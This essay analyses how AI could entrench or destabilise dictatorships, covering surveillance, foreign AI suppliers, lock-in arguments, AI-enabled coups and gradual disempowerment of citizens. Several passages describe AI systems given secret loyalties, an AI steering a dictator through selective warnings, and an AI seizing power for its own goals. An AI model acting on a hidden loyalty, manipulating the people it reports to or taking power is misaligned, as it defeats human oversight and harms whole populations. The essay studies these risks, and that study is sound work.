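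Disloyal engineers could do more to help a secret plot than an open mutiny. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine engineers secretly helping a future mutiny like Yevgeny Prigozhin's by delaying alerts for a few hours and disabling a recognition system. This would have made little difference in June 2023, because Prigozhin announced his intentions online and his columns drove up a main road in daylight. But a few hours could decide the outcome of a secret plot if loyal troops needed that time to reach the palace. The engineers would still need an ally with soldiers. A ruler could also have two separate teams watch the same officers, much as China divides surveillance among several agencies, so that both teams would have to join the plot.

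Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves, so they also depend on foreign companies. Gunitsky points out that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut them off for everyone until the order was lifted on 30 June. A government that used those models for half of its work would have had to find a substitute at once.

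Open-weight models reduce this risk, because a government can keep a copy that no supplier can switch off. It would still need chips and skilled staff, and might have to accept a less capable model. Monarchs have taken a similar risk before by relying on foreign soldiers. Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavian guards, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American's company half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion for use against internal revolts. Foreign soldiers are safer than local officers in one respect, because they have few local allies and little hope of taking the throne. But they can leave, and a software supplier can cut off its service from abroad within minutes.

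### Seeing and enforcing

Even if the engineers and suppliers are loyal, someone has to act on what the system finds. Lian argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that "seeing is not enforcing" and the burdens on them will grow in unexpected ways. One likely burden is more police work, because better detection produces more names. The police can then demand more money and power, which makes their loyalty matter more.

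AI can also watch the enforcers. Suppose soldiers receive an order to fire on a crowd, and one of them considers firing over people's heads. If he does and the regime survives, his commanders may find out and punish him. If he obeys and the regime falls, the new government will punish him. Assume that both punishments are equally severe and that his own choice does not affect whether the regime survives. Let *s* be the chance that it survives and *d* the chance that his commanders detect his disobedience. He disobeys if:

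*s* × *d* < 1 − *s*

With a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the soldier disobeys when he thinks the regime's chance of survival is below 67 per cent. If AI checks footage from every soldier's camera and detects all disobedience, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. Perfect monitoring therefore keeps him obedient at lower odds of survival, but not once he expects the regime to lose.

Many soldiers would not make this calculation. Some believe in the regime, and others would never shoot their neighbours. AI also adds less when a whole unit refuses openly, because commanders can see that without software. In Bangladesh the commanders themselves decided to refuse, so a system that reported disobedient soldiers to them would not have saved Hasina.

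Monitoring may be more useful against coups, since plotters have to sound out other officers before they act. Phone records might show that two colonels who never used to speak had begun meeting at night. But officers have many innocent reasons to meet, and the head of the agency that reads the records may be the one planning the coup. In Bulgaria in 1989, the men who removed Todor Zhivkov drew confidence from his security services' reports.

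### Could the system control the ruler?

Yuval Harari, whose 2018 essay suggested that AI might favour authoritarian regimes, described a danger it poses to them in his book *Nexus* (2024). He imagines a surveillance system waking a dictator at night to report that the defence minister is about to kill him, and to ask permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator always believes such warnings, the system can steer him through what it reports, but if he ignores one, the minister may kill him. Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable because the system needs to manipulate only one suspicious man, whereas a democracy divides power among courts, legislators and other officials.

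Ordinary errors could do harm even if the system had no goals of its own. Plotters are rare, so most warnings would be false, as they are when police search a whole population for opponents. If one minister in 1,000 is plotting in a given month, a system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about ten loyal ministers for every plotter, and a frightened ruler might dismiss them all. This could provoke a coup, because once the other ministers understood the risk, they would have a reason to act before the system flagged them.

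Harari compares the dictator to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, control what he heard. But Tiberius was able to remove Sejanus because he had a source that Sejanus did not control and soldiers who would obey another commander. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter warning of a plot. He secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer and had Sejanus executed in AD 31.

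A ruler today can do the same as long as he keeps human informants and guards. If the system flags the defence minister, guards still have to arrest him, and they can hesitate or warn the minister. They would lose that choice only if machines could also use force, as in Harari's example. A discipline official who used Zero Trust told Chen that "the final decision is always made by humans". But human review of the warnings may disappear much sooner than the guards' choice, because an aide who wrongly overrules a warning may lose his life and so may come to approve them all.

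Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. It warns that someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, a danger that combines Harari's argument with Gunitsky and Schneier's. An engineer who did this would not need to delay alerts on the night of a coup, because the system would already ignore his allies. The ruler could test for such a loyalty by staging false plots and checking whether the system reported them, but he would need technically skilled people outside the engineer's team to design the tests.

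## The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent

A dictator is never completely secure while his guards might hesitate to obey him. Several writers think AI could remove this weakness and the others that have ended dictatorships, allowing a regime to last for centuries. They call this lock-in, meaning that no ordinary route to political change remains open.

### Succession, and how machines might solve it

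The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), a book chapter he excerpts in *What the Future Holds*. He notes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

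Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it. But those leaders have to learn from freer countries to avoid falling behind them, and what they see there can weaken their belief. He therefore most fears technology that solves this succession problem and a world government that leaves no freer country to learn from.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for 1,000 more. If the risk is the same every year, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of such a regime beginning. Caplan admitted that the figure involved guesswork, and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

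Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how AI might solve the succession problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental work as well as people can.

1. The founders record their goals in detail, for example in an AI system that judges new cases as they would.
2. Computers store many copies of this record and repair any copy that differs from the rest.
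3. AI systems run the government and the army, and check their decisions against the record.
4. When the hardware wears out, the same systems move to new machines, so the regime never has to win over a new generation of officials.

The copying is the easiest part. Suppose a regime keeps three copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a particular error in a given year, and annually repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The error survives only if two copies develop it in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. But this protects only against random damage. If the AI misunderstood the founders from the start, every copy would contain the same misunderstanding, and the repairs would preserve it.

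Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, on the demanding condition that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the argument to a much wider audience with his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to be as inhumane as a ruler would like, a limit AI would not have. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, which quotes and comments on the essay, Amodei worries most about autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI that plans a ruler's strategy. He imagines AI that could break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic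 communications.

Amodei's main concern is China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He gives no probability of a permanent dictatorship, and writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

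### Four premises

These versions differ in detail, but a permanent dictatorship needs roughly four things to be true.

1. AI detects dissent before it can spread.
2. Machines replace the soldiers and workers on whom the ruler depends.
3. The regime survives the death of its leader and quarrels among his heirs.
4. No outside power overthrows it.

If each premise had a 50 per cent chance of coming true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. But they probably aren't independent, because AI that could replace an army would also be good at finding dissidents and could give one state a large lead over its rivals. If the premise about soldiers and workers had a 50 per cent chance of coming true, and each of the other three had a 90 per cent chance if it did, the chance of all four would be about 36 per cent.

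*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview that includes career advice, expresses scepticism about a permanent dictatorship because it would take "multiple unlikely steps". A regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, perhaps by taking control of a great power, and then entrench itself. That is a good reason for doubt if the steps are independent, but a weaker one if a single technology makes them all likely.

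People also disagree about how soon such AI could exist. In a later post, Amodei wrote that what he calls powerful AI is likely if the trends behind recent progress continue for another year or two. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for long periods and can be run as many copies at the same time. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei, put the chance of this by the end of 2027 below 10 per cent. Even if Amodei is right about the timing, replacing soldiers and builders would also require very large numbers of robots, because his definition covers only work done through a computer.

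### How far the risk would have to fall

To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would have to keep its yearly risk of breaking down at about 0.07 per cent. A typical regime's risk is about 5 per cent, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
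| 2.5% | 27 years | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.3% | 230 years | 74% | 5% |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

A tool that halved the risk would be a major success for any security service, but it would add only about 14 years to the median life. A ruler would have to halve the risk more than six times to reduce it from 5 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

However, the risk of a regime ending varies over time and between regimes. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about 600 years, which would be almost impossible at a steady yearly risk of 5 per cent. An average can hide such exceptions. Suppose AI made five regimes out of 100 invulnerable and had no effect on the other 95. The average yearly risk would fall only from 5 to 4.75 per cent, too little for any study to detect, yet five dictatorships would never end. Comparisons across countries can show whether AI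 helps the typical autocrat, but they can't rule out that it makes a few dictatorships permanent.

### Which endings could AI prevent?

Cheap monitoring and propaganda affect some of the ways regimes end much more than others.

| Ending | What monitoring and propaganda can do | What it would take to rule the ending out |
|---|---|---|
| Popular uprising | Find organisers early and trace protesters later | Armed machines that will fire on any crowd |
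| Lost election | Win some votes and identify opponents | Forces that will always protect a ruler who ignores the result |
| Coup | Reveal unusual contacts between officers | Machines in place of troops, with controls that nobody else can seize |
| Insurgency | Locate fighters and their supporters | Autonomous weapons that can hold territory |
| Rule change by insiders | Warn the ruler of disagreement | Leaders, human or artificial, whose goals never change |
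| Foreign invasion or break-up of the state | Very little | Military superiority over every rival and every region |

The tools that governments have now help most against uprisings and lost elections, which are common ways for regimes to end. Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a count of 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, of which protests unseated 10 and elections removed 19. If AI had prevented all 29 and changed nothing else, which is a very generous assumption, a regime's yearly risk of falling would have dropped from, say, 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Its median life would then be about 40 years, which is far from permanent.

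If much stronger AI also prevented coups, insurgencies and reform from within, the remaining dangers would be foreign imposition and the end of the state. These account for 6 per cent of regime endings in Geddes and colleagues' longer record. They would leave a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, a median life of 230 years and a 5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A nuclear-armed state probably faces a lower risk of invasion than these figures imply, but the calculation helps explain why Caplan, as well as Finnveden and his co-authors, linked permanence to world domination.

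Most entries in the table's last column depend on machines that can fight. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that states may no longer need to be popular to produce weapons, and that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would refuse. It cites the effect of drones on riflemen in Ukraine. But so far, drones have changed the kinds of workers an army needs more than they have reduced its need for people. Ukraine's drone forces still rely on thousands of pilots, mechanics and factory workers, any of whom could refuse to work for a government they hated.

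### Coups with very few people

Armed machines could also help someone seize power. Tom Davidson, who studies the threat of people using AI to take over a country, discusses it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Most coups need only a few officers to begin, but they fail if the rest of the army and the civil service refuse to cooperate. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson wrote with Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this might happen.

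- A head of government makes military and official AI systems obey him personally, then uses them to replace people who might refuse an illegal order.
- Someone who builds the systems gives them a secret loyalty, which they act on after the state has come to depend on them.
- A small group controls AI that is far better than anyone else's and uses it to plan, hack and develop weapons.

Replacing people with obedient machines could make a ruler much more likely to be obeyed. For example, a president who wants to stay in office illegally might need 20 commanders to obey him, each of whom is 80 per cent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1 per cent. If machines replace 17 of them, the chance rises to 51 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer people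 who could refuse.

Such a coup would turn a democracy into an authoritarian regime, but it could also end an existing one. A ruler who automates his army no longer has to fear mutinous soldiers, but anyone who gains control of the machines, including his own heir, can quickly remove him. Stronger AI might therefore make dictatorships shorter-lived for some years before it made any of them permanent.

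Davidson and his co-authors recommend designing military AI to refuse illegal orders, testing systems for secret loyalties, and dividing control among several institutions. These safeguards would help a democracy, but a dictator would probably adopt only the tests, since he makes the law and does not want to share control.

A commenter in an online discussion of Forethought's report raised a further problem for the would-be dictator. He has to trust his AI to take over a country at a time when he can't easily use people to keep the AI under control. If it has goals of its own, it may keep the power for itself, perhaps permanently. A lasting dictatorship needs AI that can defeat everyone else but will still obey the dictator, or the rules he leaves behind.

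### Decline, rivals and quarrels at the top

Critics of the lock-in argument expect a permanent dictatorship to ruin its own economy, because people who are afraid to report bad news or propose new ideas make poor managers and scientists. But economic failure does not always end a regime. Without advanced AI, the North Korean regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and it has passed power from father to son twice. A ruler with capable AI could also use it for research and planning, and so rely less on people who are afraid to speak up.

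Poverty is more dangerous to a dictatorship when its rivals are getting richer. If a free country's economy starts at the same size as a dictatorship's and grows two percentage points faster each year, it will be about seven times as large after a century. The free country could then afford far more weapons and computing power. AI would not necessarily close the gap, because the free country would have AI too.

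Defenders of the argument reply that a state with an early lead in AI could defeat its rivals before slow growth mattered. They also reply that rivals might not intervene. Several nuclear-armed dictatorships could coexist for a very long time, each unable to conquer the others. Caplan thought the leaders of such states would lose faith by observing freer countries, but this would not happen to AI officials with fixed goals. Caplan also warns that if countries unite under a world government to prevent some other catastrophe, they might create the conditions for permanent totalitarianism.

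The argument deals less well with quarrels among the rulers. Machines can replace generals, but someone still has to give the machines orders. If several people share control, they can fall out, and if one person has it, everyone around him has a reason to plan for his death. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that he could leave his goals with AI systems that outlive him. For that to work, his heirs would have to obey those systems, and the systems would have to prevent the heirs from changing them.

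Few rulers may want such an arrangement. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death because he thought Mao's policies had failed, and he would have gained nothing from a machine that enforced them. Most dictators also change their own policies when it suits them. Lock-in requires someone powerful enough to set it up and willing to give up the freedom to change his mind. That seems most likely in a movement with a fixed doctrine, or under a ruler who distrusts all his possible successors.

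### Errors, and AI in opponents' hands

The false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe are a strong objection to the idea that current tools could make a regime permanent, but a weaker one to the future Amodei describes, because machines could investigate every alarm and people with grievances would have little power to act on them. The ruler could still make a disastrous mistake, such as starting a war he loses.

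Roberts and Pan told Truex that no new technology automatically favours either governments or citizens. Governments learned to use social media for repression too, though many people had called it a "liberation technology" around the time of the Arab Spring. Roberts expects AI to follow the same pattern, with governments finding new methods of control and people adapting to each one. Truex, who had feared that China's government had found a way to escape revolution altogether, said their answers cheered him up a little.

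*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives examples of how AI might help citizens. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches politicians' expense claims and publishes suspicious items. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to investigate political questions learned roughly as much as those who used ordinary internet searches. Page adds that these benefits depend on AI that serves its user and on competition among AI companies. Censored chatbots in China do badly on the first condition.

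He also describes a "universal Stasi system", in which one AI agent watches each citizen. If each agent processed 50,000 tokens a day, more than most people say and write, the computing for 1.4 billion people would cost about $2.6 billion a year at $0.10 per million tokens. That is just over 1 per cent of the Taiwanese estimate of China's 2019 spending on "stability maintenance". Recording every conversation would cost much more, and someone would still have to act on the alerts.

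To keep adapting to the state's methods, opponents must also survive each round and be able to get the technology. Advanced AI runs in large data centres, which a government can find and control. Dissidents can use open-weight models, but a state with far more computing power could run better models and many more copies of them. The lock-in argument works only if that gap becomes very large, and Roberts is probably right if it stays small.

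### Losing leverage without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do the work and staff the army. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

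AI could weaken the connection in a few steps, none of which requires a plot.

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that don't lose business.
2. The government collects less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI companies.
3. Officials use AI to draft laws, decide cases and guard buildings, partly to keep up with other countries.
4. Strikes, tax protests and refusals to serve become less costly to the government, so it has less reason to compromise.

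Citizens could lose most of their economic importance with no visible political effect until strikes stopped working. Suppose workers provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue and half of them strike. The government loses 40 per cent of its revenue while the strike lasts, so if meeting their demands would cost 10 per cent, it gives in. If workers provide only 40 per cent of revenue, the strike costs 20 per cent and the government still gives in. Once they provide less than 20 per cent, the strike costs less than the demands, and the government does better to wait.

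In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that such mechanisms don't require AI to replace human labour completely, and that the dangers they describe are already visible to varying degrees. However, the economic change is far from complete. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions through economic concentration as an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences, and thinks AI might equally bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

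The closest existing examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Their rulers can often ignore demands for a vote. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman pay for public jobs and services to keep people content. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, wrongly groups both countries with Venezuela when it claims that most citizens of all three live in "abject poverty". Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens therefore seems to help an existing autocrat more than it harms an established democracy. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, while a state with very strong AI might not.

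Kulveit and colleagues expect democracies to keep holding elections, but expect those elections to matter less. Politicians would still compete for votes but would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. Such a country would not be authoritarian as long as voters could remove the government, but the next leader could more easily make it a dictatorship. If he refused to leave office, a general strike would do him little harm, and he would have few human soldiers left to disobey him.

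Amodei similarly writes that democracy depends on the population being necessary to the economy. He hopes that AI companies and wealthy people will choose not to exploit their advantage, and that governments will intervene. Mowshowitz replies that people will lose their economic leverage no matter how governments distribute the wealth.

*Position* proposes passing a "token tax" on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for pensions or a basic income, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI companies for revenue. Citizens would keep the money only as long as they could stop the government from taking it away.
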